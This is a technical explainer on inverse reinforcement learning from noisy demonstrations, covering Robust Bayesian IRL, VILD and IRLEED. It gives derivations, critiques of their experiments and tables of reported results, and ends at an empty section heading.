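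Robust Bayesian IRL, which Zheng and colleagues proposed in 2014, works without a judge. It keeps the Boltzmann likelihood of plain Bayesian IRL but gives every recorded action its own β, which the learner infers together with the reward. An action can look unreliable only relative to some reward, and the estimated reward depends on which actions the learner trusts. The method handles this circularity with expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between estimating each action's β with the reward held fixed (the E-step) and improving the reward with those estimates held fixed (the M-step). The output is a reward function, plus a reliability score for each action.

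### A prior for sparse noise

Each β lies between 0, where the action has no influence on the reward, and 1. If noise is sparse, most of the βs should be close to 1, and a few should be able to fall close to 0 without much penalty. Zheng and colleagues say that it is hard to find a well-known distribution on this interval with that shape (although a beta distribution with both parameters below 1 also peaks at the two ends). They therefore write

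$$\beta = e^{-u^2},$$

where $u$ can be any real number. A $u$ of 0 gives β = 1, a $u$ of 1 gives 0.37 and a $u$ of 2 gives 0.018. The prior on $u$ is a Laplace distribution,

$$p(u) = \frac{\kappa}{2}\, e^{-\kappa |u|},$$

which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails. (The paper's own symbols for β, $u$ and κ are α, γ and β.)

The natural alternative is a Gaussian prior on $u$, and Zheng and colleagues test one with the same height at zero. With κ² = 1.5, their setting in the experiments, the two priors imply the following probabilities for β:

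| Range of β | Laplace prior on $u$ | Gaussian prior on $u$ |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 32.8% | 38.2% |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 31.1% | 41.7% |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 20.5% | 18.1% |
| Below 0.1 | 15.6% | 2.0% |

The Laplace prior's tails matter more than its sharp peak, since the Gaussian puts slightly more probability above 0.9. Moving $u$ from 2 to 3 lowers the log density by 1.2 under the Laplace and by 5.9 under the Gaussian. An action that fits the reward very badly still keeps a moderate β under the Gaussian, because the prior heavily penalizes moving $u$ any further out.

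The technique comes from image recognition. Zhang, Yeung and Xing (2012), in *Supervised Probabilistic Robust Embedding with Sparse Noise*, used a Laplace prior for photographs of faces partly hidden by sunglasses or a scarf. Their classifier mislabeled 51.7% of the face images with a Gaussian noise model, 42.3% with a Laplace model and 21.9% with a model that combined both kinds of noise. On a sonar dataset not known to contain sparse noise, the Laplace model alone had a higher error rate than the Gaussian one (50.4% against 42.2%). Robust Bayesian IRL uses the Laplace prior alone, so these results suggest it may perform poorly when the noise is not sparse.

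### Rewriting the Laplace prior

The Laplace density has a kink at zero. Multiplied by the likelihood of a wrong action, it can also produce several peaks and dips, which makes sampling inefficient. Zheng and colleagues get around this by writing the Laplace distribution as a mixture of infinitely many Gaussians:

$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\,e^{-\kappa|u|} = \int_0^\infty \mathcal{N}(u \mid 0, v)\;\frac{\kappa^2}{2}\,e^{-\kappa^2 v/2}\,dv.$$

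In other words, we first draw a variance $v$ from an exponential distribution with rate κ²/2, then draw $u$ from a Gaussian with that variance. *Uncovering latent territorial structure in ICFES Saber 11 performance* (2025), a statistical analysis of Colombian school exams, includes a full proof of the identity.

The original paper mistakenly prints the Laplace density with κ² in both places where the identity requires κ. The exponential distribution has a mean of 2/κ², so $u$ must have a variance of 2/κ². This is the variance of a Laplace distribution with rate κ, whereas a rate of κ² would give 2/κ⁴. The algorithm uses the mixture, so its updates are correct for rate κ, and the reported setting of 1.5 corresponds to κ ≈ 1.22.

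### The E-step

For each action, the learner now has two hidden quantities, $u$ and $v$. It is easier to work with the precision $\omega = 1/v$. Given the current reward $R$, the joint posterior is

$$P(u,\omega \mid s,a;R) \;\propto\; P(a \mid s,u;R)\;\sqrt{\omega}\;e^{-\omega u^2/2}\;e^{-\kappa^2/(2\omega)}\;\omega^{-2},$$

where $P(a \mid s,u;R)$ is the Boltzmann probability with $\beta = e^{-u^2}$. The factor $\omega^{-2}$ comes from changing variables from $v$ to ω.

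This posterior has no closed form. The method approximates it by a product $q_1(u)\,q_2(\omega)$, as if the two quantities were independent, and looks for the product closest to the true posterior. The standard recipe sets the log of each factor to the average of the log posterior over the other factor. For ω this gives

$$\ln q_2(\omega) = -\tfrac{3}{2}\ln\omega - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\omega\,\mathbb{E}[u^2] - \frac{\kappa^2}{2\omega} + \text{const},$$

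which is an inverse Gaussian distribution with mean

$$\mathbb{E}[\omega] = \frac{\kappa}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[u^2]}}.$$

*Inverse Ising problem in continuous time* (2017), a physics paper that uses the same mixture, has the matching result for a known $u$, with an average precision of κ/|u|. For $u$ the recipe gives

$$q_1(u) \;\propto\; P(a \mid s,u;R)\;\mathcal{N}\big(u \mid 0,\, 1/\mathbb{E}[\omega]\big).$$

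The average of $u^2$ under $q_1$ still has no formula, so the learner estimates it by importance sampling:

1. Find the peak of $q_1$ for $u \ge 0$. The function is symmetric, so one half is enough.
2. Fit a Gaussian with the same peak and curvature.
3. Draw samples from the Gaussian and weight each one by the ratio of $q_1$ to the Gaussian at that point.
4. Take the weighted average of $u^2$, update E[ω] and return to step 1 until both numbers settle.
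5. Use the last set of samples to estimate the averages of β and β².

If an action is consistent with the current reward, its likelihood favours a small $u$, so E[ω] rises, the Gaussian narrows, and the next round pushes $u$ closer to zero. If the action is inconsistent with the reward, the Gaussian widens and $u$ can move further from zero. Zheng and colleagues report that a stable estimate takes fewer than 80 samples on average and that the loop usually converges in under 10 rounds.

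Treating $u$ and ω as independent can make the posterior for $u$ too narrow. If every option in a state has the same value, the action contains no information, so the posterior for $u$ should equal the prior, which has a standard deviation of √2/κ ≈ 1.15. The loop instead settles at a standard deviation of 1/κ ≈ 0.82. The approximation therefore removes some of the tail that was the reason for choosing a Laplace prior.

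### The M-step

With the reliabilities fixed, each action contributes

$$\mathbb{E}[\beta]\,Q^*(s,a) \;-\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\ln \sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*(s,a')}\Big]$$

to the quantity that the reward should maximise. The second term has no closed form either, so the method replaces it with a known upper bound that is quadratic in the values and needs only the averages of β and β². Since the term has a minus sign, the result is a lower bound on the whole objective. The bound in the paper changes if one adds the same constant to every value in a state, whereas the Boltzmann probabilities do not, so it can introduce preferences that the behaviour does not support.

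The learner then runs Ramachandran and Amir's random-walk sampler with this objective in place of the usual likelihood, and takes the mean of the sampled rewards as the new reward. Textbook EM chooses a reward that maximizes, or at least improves, the objective, so the fit never gets worse from one round to the next. Using the mean of the samples does not guarantee this. The method also returns a single reward function rather than the distribution over rewards that plain Bayesian IRL provides.

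### The pull of a wrong action

As derived earlier for plain Bayesian IRL with β = 1, a trip on the worse road makes the log-likelihood fall at rate $p$ as the value gap $g$ between the roads grows, where $p$ is the Boltzmann probability of choosing the better road. This rate is 0.731 at a gap of 1 and 0.993 at a gap of 5, so the choices that look worst lower the estimated gap most strongly.

Now suppose that the learner assumes 10% of actions are random. The probability of the worse road becomes $0.9(1-p) + 0.05$, since a random choice between two roads takes the worse one half the time. Differentiating the logarithm gives the new pull:

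$$\frac{0.9\,p\,(1-p)}{0.9\,(1-p)+0.05} \;=\; p \times \frac{0.9\,(1-p)}{0.9\,(1-p)+0.05}.$$

The fraction on the right is the probability that the wrong action was a genuine choice rather than a random one. It is 83% at a gap of 1 and 11% at a gap of 5, which reduces the pull to 0.606 and 0.107 respectively.

Robust Bayesian IRL does the same with a continuous range of reliabilities in place of two. The pull is the average of $\beta/(1+e^{-\beta g})$ over the posterior for β, given that the driver took the worse road. Numerical integration with κ² = 1.5 gives these figures:

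| Value gap | Plain Boltzmann, β = 1 | 10% of actions random | Gaussian prior on $u$ | Laplace prior on $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.606 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.107 | 0.33 | 0.14 |

At a gap of 5, one wrong choice cancels 148 right ones in the plain model, but about 7 with the Laplace prior.

*Few-Shot Bayesian Imitation Learning with Logical Program Policies* (2019) uses the random-action model in the middle of the table, but its method learns a policy and no reward. In one of its tests on the game of Nim, a random action replaced the demonstrator's choice with probability 0.2. A learner that assumed no noise failed to find any policy consistent with the demonstrations within its search budget. Assuming a very small noise rate worked consistently well, even though it was far below the true rate. Most of the benefit seems to come from allowing for gross errors rather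 than from estimating their frequency accurately.

These methods ignore a wrong action only after the rest of the record has shown that it is wrong. While the estimated gap is small, the action still has a large influence on the learned reward. Brown and colleagues therefore note that robust Bayesian IRL needs most demonstrations to come from experts in order to identify the anomalous ones. If most of the record is bad, the same procedure will mark the good drivers as outliers.

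### Why one β per action is too little

The posterior for an action's β depends only on the state, the action and the current reward, not on who was driving. In the two-road example, the method therefore gives all 19 trips on the worse road the same reliability, even though 9 were slips by competent drivers and 10 were by drivers who always go that way.

Giving each action its own β is therefore equivalent to using a different choice curve for everyone, one that makes large mistakes less surprising. If the learner fits this curve exactly to the 81 and 19 trips, with κ² = 1.5 and a flat prior on the gap, it estimates a gap of about 2.9. The true gap is 2.20, and the plain method gives 1.45. Without the bad drivers, plain Bayesian IRL gets the gap exactly right, but the robust version estimates just over 7. Under its prior, many actions are unreliable, so it discounts ordinary slips and overestimates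 how much the roads differ.

It also can't correct the ranking in the three-road example, where bad drivers made the worst road more popular than the second-best one. For any β above zero, the Boltzmann model gives the better of two roads the higher probability, and averaging over β preserves that order. A learner with a separate weight for each road will therefore still rank the worst road second.

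Sharing one β across a whole trajectory helps, because each action is then evidence about the others. At a gap of 1, a wrong choice is only 1.9 times as likely from a random driver as from a reliable one, but ten in a row are about 490 times as likely. The algorithm changes little, since the likelihood in the posterior for $u$ becomes a product over the trajectory. Zheng and colleagues use this version in their grid-world test, but they do not score the reliability of individual actions in either of their experiments.

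### The grid-world experiment

In the simulated test, an agent crosses a grid to reach a terminal state at the lowest total cost. Zheng and colleagues used grids of several sizes, drew the costs at random and generated trajectories from the Boltzmann model. They drew β from a distribution with a mean of 0.1 for a random 10% of the trajectories and 0.9 for the rest, with a standard deviation of 0.03 in both cases.

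They compared three learners: the full method, the version with a Gaussian prior, and plain Bayesian IRL with β = 1. Four measures covered the reward, the policy and the detection of bad trajectories:

- the mean squared error of the learned reward
- a score for how well the learned action probabilities rank the actions in each state, compared with their order under the true reward
- the average estimated reliability of good trajectories divided by that of bad ones
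- the AUC for separating good trajectories from bad ones

Plain Bayesian IRL does not estimate reliability, so its scores on the last two measures use the average probability it assigned to a trajectory's actions. The Laplace version did best on all four measures, the Gaussian version came second and plain Bayesian IRL did poorly. These results and a comparison of how detection improves over the rounds of EM appear only as plots, so the paper gives the order of the methods but no numbers for the size of the advantage.

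The test favours the method because the bad trajectories come from the model's own family, as Boltzmann choices with a lower β. They also may not be very bad. The paper draws rewards from a Gaussian, N(0, 100), and if 100 is the variance, differences of 10 between actions are common. An agent with β = 0.1 would then still take the better of two such actions 73% of the time, so its errors would be milder than the gross errors that define sparse noise.

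Zheng and colleagues chose κ² = 1.5 and another parameter, η = 0.5, "after careful tuning", and describe no separate data for tuning. They took less care with the Gaussian's width, which they set by matching the Laplace's height at zero. A Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1.07 instead of 0.65 would match the Laplace's 15.6% chance of a β below 0.1 and have 24% of its probability above 0.9, compared with the Laplace's 33%. This wider Gaussian might have performed much more like the Laplace.

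The parameter η is supposed to weaken the prior by multiplying its logarithm, but the paper's formula instead raises each likelihood to the power 1/η, which is 2 here. The most likely $u$ stays the same, but the posterior becomes narrower than the stated model implies. The algorithm relies on averages over that posterior.

The comparison does not include a plain learner with a single fitted β, so the gain over β = 1 could come partly from added flexibility rather than from spotting bad trajectories. It also omits maximum-entropy IRL, which Perdikis (2023) later tested with sparse noise on a 5×5 grid in *Investigating the Extent to which Inverse Reinforcement Learning can Learn Rewards from Noisy Demonstrations*. Each record had 200 trajectories, and in the bad ones the agent took a non-optimal action with probability one half at every step. Maximum-entropy IRL tolerated this noise to some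 extent but was more vulnerable when all demonstrators shared the same random distortions in their policy. Perdikis did not test the robust method, but the result suggests that plain Bayesian IRL at β = 1 may be a weak baseline for sparse noise.

### The Shenzhen taxis

The second experiment used real taxi routes in a part of Shenzhen with about 500 road segments. Zheng and colleagues selected more than 3,000 trajectories and learned a cost for each segment. Trips to different destinations count as different decision problems, which share all costs except at the terminal state. In the training set, 90% of the trips carried passengers, and the other 10% were either trips by empty taxis or obvious detours that people had labelled. The test set, 15% of the trajectories, contained no empty taxis.

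The main measure was how well each learned reward predicted the test trips. The negative log-likelihoods for the robust method cluster around 0.04, or an average probability of about 96% for each recorded action. The paper shows the distributions for the other two methods only in a plot, where they are clearly worse. In other plots, the robust method detects empty taxis best in training sets from four different days, and its AUC declines when κ² is large. Over the tested range, from 0.5 to 4.0, the prior probability of a β below 0.1 falls from 34% to 5%, so a learner with a high κ is slow to treat any trip as unreliable.

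The prediction score favours overconfident models because Zheng and colleagues define a trip's likelihood as the average of the probabilities of its actions. If drivers choose the better road 90% of the time, a model that correctly predicts 90% scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, but a model that predicts 100% scores 0.90. The robust method tends to exaggerate value gaps in the two-road example, which would raise its score. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities would have avoided this problem.

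Zheng and colleagues also conclude from the results that sparse noise is quite common in real driving data. The experiment can't show this, because they made 10% of the training set anomalous. It does show that the method can handle real anomalies that did not come from a Boltzmann model, which the grid-world experiments could not test. The detection of empty taxis is the most convincing part, because the labels came from outside the model.

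Each road segment had a separate cost, with no features such as speed limit or road type. A segment with few trips therefore has little data to offset a bad driver's choices, and the method cannot use data from similar roads. Zheng and colleagues leave the use of features to future work.

### Random behaviour and hostile behaviour

The lowest reliability in the model, β = 0, stands for random choice, but the driver of an empty taxi is looking for passengers and may do so very skilfully. The method cannot represent this behaviour. It can still discard the trip, because random choice explains it poorly, but better than careful pursuit of the passenger's interests does.

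This matters most for deliberate cheats. A driver choosing at random between two roads would take the worse one ten times in a row with probability 1 in 1,024, and any positive β makes that even less likely. A negative β would fit a cheat who does this much better, and each of the cheat's choices would then be evidence for the other road. Robust Bayesian IRL can only reduce a cheat's influence towards zero. Cheats who favour the same detour also reinforce each other, while the errors of random drivers spread over all the available roads. If enough trips use the detour, the learned reward will start to favour it, and the E-step will then assign those trips high reliability.

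### Later work

*Hierarchical Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2015) proposed another Bayesian framework that models suboptimal experts and includes most earlier IRL algorithms as special cases. Later work on Bayesian methods has mostly focused on speed and scale and has kept a single β. For example, *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* mentions the sparse-noise model but uses the ordinary Boltzmann likelihood.

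Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that most current Bayesian IRL methods still require the designer to specify β, as does their own method, which scales to video games with raw pixels as input. In grid worlds, they tested four types of expert, ranging from random to optimal, and trained the learner on each expert with each of the four βs. With little data, the learner did best when it assumed a lower β than the true one. Overall, a slight underestimate was safer than an overestimate, which agrees with the earlier simulations of misjudged rationality. Bajgar and colleagues describe estimating β from the demonstrations as an exciting direction for future work. Robust Bayesian IRL had done this on small problems twelve years earlier.

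*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) instead varies reliability by reward feature, giving each feature its own β to represent how much attention the demonstrator paid to it. It uses one set of βs for ordinary demonstrations and another for demonstrations in which people were told what to attend to, with the same reward for both. The likelihood of a trajectory depends on the product of each feature's β and its weight, so in ordinary demonstrations a feature that people overlooked looks the same as one they don't care about. The targeted demonstrations help separate the two, but they require a robot that can ask for them.

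## How can a learner estimate the reliability of each demonstrator?

Robust Bayesian IRL can't tell whether a poor choice was a competent driver's occasional mistake or a bad driver's habit, because it evaluates each choice without using the driver's identity. Suppose ten drivers made the 100 trips in the two-road example, ten each. Nine of them took the better road on nine of their ten trips, and the tenth never took it. For simplicity, let β be either 1 (reliable) or 0 (random), with prior odds of 9 to 1 in favour of 1.

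A learner that judges each trip separately models the share of trips on the better road as $0.9p + 0.05$, where $p$ is the probability that a driver with β = 1 chooses it. The recorded share is 0.81, so $p$ is 0.844 and the estimated gap is 1.69. That is better than the pooled estimate of 1.45 but well below the true gap of 2.20.

A learner that gives each driver a single β can use all ten trips as evidence about it. For a driver who took the better road $k$ times, the reliability is

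$$P(\beta = 1 \mid k) = \frac{0.9\,p^k(1-p)^{10-k}}{0.9\,p^k(1-p)^{10-k} + 0.1\,(1/2)^{10}}.$$

EM alternates between this formula and a new estimate of $p$, and converges to a gap of about 2.20. The reliability is 0.997 for each good driver and about one in a million for the bad one. Random choice is a poor explanation for ten wrong turns in a row, but a competent driver would make them only once in 10 billion attempts. The learner therefore discards the bad driver's wrong turns but keeps the good drivers' mistakes, which it needs to estimate the size of the gap.

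This works only with several trips per driver. With one trip each, the two calculations are identical. A competent driver who by chance took the worse road four times in ten would get a reliability of 0.33.

Knowing which driver made each trip can also lead the learner to rank the roads the wrong way round. If four of the ten drivers always took the worse road, the pooled record would still favour the better one by 54 trips to 46. But the driver-by-driver likelihood would have two peaks, a correct one where the six good drivers are reliable and a wrong one where the four bad drivers are. The wrong peak is about 3.4 times as high, because the model fits a driver who never varies better than one who slips once in ten trips. EM still finds the right peak if it starts from the pooled estimate, but a more thorough search would find the higher peak and get the ranking wrong.

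### VILD: intended and executed actions

*VILD* (Tangkaratt, Han et al., 2019) extends this idea to robot control, where an action consists of continuous values, such as the force at each joint. It assumes that every demonstrator intends the right action but may carry it out badly. At each step, demonstrator $k$ draws an intended action $a$ from the optimal policy but executes a noisy version $u$. The learner sees $u$ but not $a$. The noise is Gaussian with covariance $C_k$, which is small for an expert and large for an amateur.

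The learner doesn't know the optimal policy, so it replaces it with the maximum-entropy model:

$$p(\tau, k) = \frac{p(k)\,p(s_1)}{Z}\prod_t P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,u_t)\int e^{r(s_t,a)}\,\mathcal{N}(u_t \mid a, C_k)\,da.$$

Fitting $r$ and the $C_k$ by maximum likelihood requires an integral over every possible intention, and the constant $Z$ requires another over every possible trajectory. Neither is feasible for a robot with many joints. VILD replaces both with bounds. For any distribution $q$ over intended actions,

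$$\ln\int e^{r(s,a)}\,\mathcal{N}(u\mid a,C_k)\,da \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[r(s,a) + \ln\mathcal{N}(u\mid a,C_k) - \ln q(a)\big].$$

By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The two sides are equal when $q$ is the correct distribution of the intended action given the executed one. A neural network learns to produce this $q$.

For example, suppose a driver steers 10 degrees to the left while the current reward favours going straight, with $r(a) = -a^2/50$ for an angle of $a$ degrees. The average inferred intention is 9.6 degrees if the driver's steering noise has a standard deviation of 1 degree, but only 2 degrees if the standard deviation is 10 degrees. An expert's unusual action therefore changes the reward more than the same action by an amateur, which the learner attributes mostly to noise.

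Tightening a similar bound on $\ln Z$ is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with an entropy bonus, so a standard algorithm can solve it. The learner alternates between improving a policy for the current reward and adjusting the reward so that demonstrators score higher than that policy. Because $\ln Z$ enters the likelihood with a minus sign, the combined objective isn't a bound on the likelihood. It equals the likelihood only if both approximations are exact.

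If the noise is zero for every demonstrator, intended and executed actions coincide and VILD becomes maximum-entropy IRL. But the learner could also attribute all the demonstrated behaviour to noise. A Gaussian's normalising constant usually prevents this by lowering the likelihood as the covariance grows, but here the constant appears in both halves of the objective and cancels. Tangkaratt and colleagues add it back as a penalty.

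The last component is reweighted sampling. When updating the reward, the learner draws demonstrators in proportion to their estimated precision, the sum of the entries of $C_k^{-1}$, and weights each sample by $\min(p(k)/\tilde p(k),\,1)$, where $p$ and $\tilde p$ are the original and new sampling distributions. This weight would exactly undo the change in sampling if it weren't capped at 1. The cap gives demonstrator $k$ a total weight of $\min(p(k), \tilde p(k))$, so the influence of imprecise demonstrators stays reduced.

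### VILD's results in simulated control

Tangkaratt and colleagues trained an optimal policy for each of four simulated bodies and added noise to create ten demonstrators per task. In one version the noise was Gaussian, as the model assumes. In the other it grew over time and with the size of the action, as it does in human movement. The table gives average returns, with the average demonstrator calculated from the ten individual scores:

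| Task and noise | Optimal policy | Average demonstrator | Maximum-entropy IRL | VILD without reweighting | VILD with reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, Gaussian | 4,624 | 1,546 | 1,192 | 1,848 | 4,559 |
| HalfCheetah, growing | 4,624 | 1,151 | 177 | 1,159 | 4,394 |
| Ant, Gaussian | 4,349 | 1,033 | 731 | 1,426 | 3,719 |
| Ant, growing | 4,349 | 1,018 | 775 | 1,072 | 3,396 |
| Walker2d, Gaussian | 4,963 | 1,904 | 1,795 | 2,132 | 3,470 |
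| Walker2d, growing | 4,963 | 1,261 | 752 | 1,244 | 3,115 |
| Humanoid, Gaussian | 5,093 | 2,946 | 3,038 | 4,840 | 3,781 |
| Humanoid, growing | 5,093 | 1,872 | 4,132 | 3,610 | 4,600 |

Full VILD achieves 1.8 to 3.8 times the average demonstrator's return on the first three bodies. With the noise model but no reweighting, VILD stays within 400 points of the average demonstrator's return on those bodies, so most of the gain comes from the reweighting.

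The noise levels in the Gaussian version, which range from 0.01 for the best demonstrator to 1.0 for the worst, explain why. If the learner estimated them exactly, the capped weights would give the best demonstrator about 66% of the influence on the reward, the next two 32% together, and the other seven less than 2%. In effect, the learner trains on the three best demonstrators. This is still an achievement, because it has to identify them itself. Tangkaratt and colleagues report that the estimated noise ranks the demonstrators correctly, although the values are less accurate for the worst ones.

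Selection also has drawbacks. VILD outperformed its best demonstrator only on HalfCheetah. On Humanoid with Gaussian noise, reweighting lowered the return from 4,840 to 3,781, possibly because it biases the reward updates. The mediocre demonstrators in that task were also quite good (the one with the fifth-lowest noise level scored 5,220), so ignoring them discarded useful data.

Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues added two tests in which the noise model is wrong in *Variational Imitation Learning with Diverse-quality Demonstrations* (2020). In a moon-landing task, they created bad demonstrators by perturbing the parameters of a good policy. VILD with reweighting still learned to land well, and gave the best three demonstrators relatively small covariances. In the other test, a simulated robot arm learned from crowdsourced human demonstrations to reach for an object. VILD did better than most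 of its rivals. It did about as well as InfoGAIL, a method that learns several styles of behaviour, when the experimenters chose InfoGAIL's best style, which required the true reward.

The labels that identify demonstrators don't indicate their quality. Without labels, a learner can treat each trajectory as coming from a different demonstrator. A trajectory with hundreds of actions contains enough evidence to estimate its demonstrator's reliability, but a single trip with one decision does not.

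VILD learns a reward, but both papers evaluate only the resulting policy. The model also cannot represent a demonstrator who skilfully pursues the wrong goal, because that demonstrator's actions differ from the optimal ones in a consistent direction, while VILD's noise is centred on the intended action.

### IRLEED: precision and reward bias

Beliaev and Pedarsani model wrong goals explicitly in IRLEED. With linear rewards, demonstrator $i$ follows the soft policy for the weights $\theta + \varepsilon_i$, the shared reward plus a personal bias, with precision $\beta_i$:

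$$\pi_i(a\mid s) = e^{\beta_i[Q_i(s,a) - V_i(s)]}, \qquad V_i(s) = \frac{1}{\beta_i}\ln\sum_a e^{\beta_i Q_i(s,a)},$$

where $Q_i$ is the soft value under $\theta + \varepsilon_i$. IRLEED chooses θ and all the $\beta_i$ and $\varepsilon_i$ to maximise the likelihood of the whole record.

The gradients follow from the earlier derivation of maximum-entropy IRL. Multiply the soft value recursion by $\beta_i$. The products $\beta_i Q_i$ and $\beta_i V_i$ then satisfy the ordinary recursion with reward weights

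$$w_i = \beta_i(\theta + \varepsilon_i).$$

So demonstrator $i$ contributes an ordinary maximum-entropy likelihood, and its gradient with respect to $w_i$ is the observed features minus the expected ones, $d_i = \hat\mu_i - \mu(\pi_i)$. The chain rule gives the rest:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \sum_i \beta_i d_i, \qquad \nabla_{\varepsilon_i}\mathcal{L} = \beta_i d_i, \qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\beta_i} = (\theta+\varepsilon_i)\cdot d_i.$$

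The gradient for θ sums the mismatches of all demonstrators, giving more weight to precise ones. The gradient for $\varepsilon_i$ moves one demonstrator's personal reward towards what that person did more often than the model predicted. The product in the gradient for $\beta_i$ is the return the demonstrator achieved minus the return the model predicted, both measured by the reward the demonstrator seems to pursue. The learner raises $\beta_i$ if the demonstrator did better than predicted and lowers it if the demonstrator did worse.

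Setting every $\varepsilon_i$ to zero and every $\beta_i$ to 1 makes all the $w_i$ equal to θ. The gradient for θ is then proportional to the pooled features minus the expected features, so the method reduces to maximum-entropy IRL.

For the two-road record, one round of updates starts from the maximum-entropy solution, a gap of 1.45, at which the model predicts that each driver takes the better road 81% of the time. The mismatch is +0.09 for each good driver and −0.81 for the bad one, which sums to zero across all drivers. With a step size of 0.5, each good driver's β rises to 1.07 and bias becomes +0.045, while the bad driver's β falls to 0.41 and bias becomes −0.405. Refitting θ with these values widens the gap to 1.76.

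In later rounds, if β reaches zero before the bias grows past −θ, the learner treats the bad driver as random. If the bias grows past −θ first, the learner concludes that the driver prefers the other road, and β starts to rise again. Under both explanations, the driver's choices don't distort the reward very much, but the two lead to different predictions about what the driver will do next.

### Separating the shared reward from the biases

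The likelihood doesn't determine how to divide a demonstrator's reward between θ and $\varepsilon_i$, because adding any vector to θ and subtracting it from every $\varepsilon_i$ leaves all the $w_i$ unchanged. As Beliaev and Pedarsani note, the learner could even set θ to zero and explain each person with a separate reward. They prevent this by penalising the size of the biases $\varepsilon_i$, because they assume everyone's reward is close to the shared one.

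For linear rewards and a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i\|\varepsilon_i\|^2$, the effect is easy to derive. At a solution, each bias satisfies $\lambda\varepsilon_i = \beta_i d_i$, while the gradient for θ requires $\sum_i\beta_i d_i = 0$. Together they give

$$\sum_i \varepsilon_i = 0.$$

θ is therefore the plain average of the rewards that the demonstrators seem to pursue. Maximum-entropy IRL on pooled data averages what people do, and penalised IRLEED averages what they want. This helps when errors in different directions cancel out. A bias that everyone shares doesn't cancel, and it becomes part of θ.

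The penalty also depends on scale. Halving θ and every bias while doubling every β leaves behaviour unchanged but cuts the penalty to a quarter. Something else has to fix the scale, such as a constraint on the average β. In the experiments, each β starts from a preset value and training is short, which probably limits the problem.

For complex tasks, Beliaev and Pedarsani combine the model with inverse soft-Q learning, which trains a single neural network for $Q(s,a)$. This network determines both the policy and, through $r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$, the reward. The learner doesn't have to solve a new planning problem after every change to the reward, and it can train offline, from recorded data alone. IRLEED adds a $\beta_i$ and a small extra network for each demonstrator. The extra network changes $Q$ directly instead of the reward, so in these experiments $\varepsilon_i$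 is an error in long-run value.

### IRLEED's grid worlds

The first experiment compared IRLEED with maximum-entropy IRL in simulated grid worlds where every cell had its own reward weight. Beliaev and Pedarsani tested all 121 combinations of 11 precision levels and 11 accuracy levels, running each with 100 random seeds. Each run had five demonstrators with 40 trajectories each. IRLEED's policy earned 30.3% more reward on average than maximum-entropy IRL's. The advantage was largest for demonstrators who were precise but inaccurate, which supports modelling the bias as well as the noise.

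In the setting where maximum-entropy IRL overvalued the top-left corner, IRLEED removed most of the excess reward.

These conditions suit the method well because the demonstrators follow the behavioural model it assumes, and their biases are independent with a mean of zero, so the biases tend to cancel out. The score may also exaggerate the improvement in the learned reward. It measures the return of a policy that chooses actions with probability proportional to their exponentiated values, so doubling the learned reward would make the choices less random and could raise the return. Comparing the best policies for the two learned rewards would have avoided this problem.

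### Balancing a pole and landing on the moon

In the Cartpole and Lunar Lander tasks, three simulated demonstrators provided the data for each run. The comparison included ILEED, an earlier method that estimates expertise but clones behaviour and learns no reward. The results are averages over 30 seeds, as a percentage of the best demonstrator's return:

| Task and demonstrators | Average demonstrator | Inverse soft-Q, online | IRLEED, online | ILEED, offline | Inverse soft-Q, offline | IRLEED, offline |
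|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, imprecise and inaccurate | 58% | 97% | 155% | 138% | 96% | 156% |
| Cartpole, precise but inaccurate | 64% | 103% | 109% | 105% | 95% | 105% |
| Lunar Lander, imprecise and inaccurate | 46% | 68% | 128% | 84% | 81% | 134% |
| Lunar Lander, precise but inaccurate | 57% | 94% | 130% | 85% | 99% | 114% |

IRLEED did better than the best demonstrator in every row, though this is easier when the best demonstrator is poor. In the first row, that demonstrator scored 260 out of a possible 500 in Cartpole, so IRLEED's 155% is a score of about 403.

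IRLEED's lead over ILEED is large in Lunar Lander, but the two tied offline in Cartpole with precise, inaccurate demonstrators. On clean data, IRLEED made no real difference, scoring 98% offline in Lunar Lander, compared with 99% for inverse soft-Q learning and 101% for ILEED.

Beliaev and Pedarsani again generated the demonstrators from the same form of model that IRLEED fits. They took a well-trained $Q$ network, added the output of a randomly initialised network as bias, and sampled actions with a given β. Real people's errors are unlikely to match this form so closely.

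### Atari games and a hopping robot

The Atari experiment combined recordings of a trained program (dataset A) with recordings of skilled human players (dataset B). The table shows average game scores over five seeds:

| Game and data | ILEED | Inverse soft-Q | IRLEED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders, A and B | 802 | 755 | 910 |
| Space Invaders, A only | 783 | 754 | 768 |
| Space Invaders, B only | 110 | 179 | 123 |
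| Qbert, A and B | 5,511 | 8,182 | 9,336 |
| Qbert, A only | 5,926 | 8,092 | 8,049 |
| Qbert, B only | 0 | 809 | 1,087 |

On the combined data, IRLEED scored on average 17% higher than inverse soft-Q learning and 41% higher than ILEED. It showed no clear gain on the program's recordings alone, and it did worse than inverse soft-Q learning on the human Space Invaders data.

The human players scored higher than the program in both games (1,801 against 1,285 in Space Invaders, and 17,340 against 14,760 in Qbert), but their recordings were hard to learn from because they came from screenshots of web browsers, with different colours and timing. The experiment shows that IRLEED can benefit from a mismatched data source that barely helps inverse soft-Q learning. It provides little evidence about whether the method can identify unskilled people. All the learned policies scored well below both sets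 of demonstrators.

The last experiment used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The training data combined 1,000 recorded steps each from an expert policy (with a return of 3,457), a partly trained one (2,121) and a barely trained one (216). IRLEED learned a better policy from this mixture than inverse soft-Q learning did, averaged over 15 runs. Both methods did better when they trained on the expert's data alone, so knowing which demonstrator was the expert still helped more than estimating it.

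### No guarantee of recovering the reward

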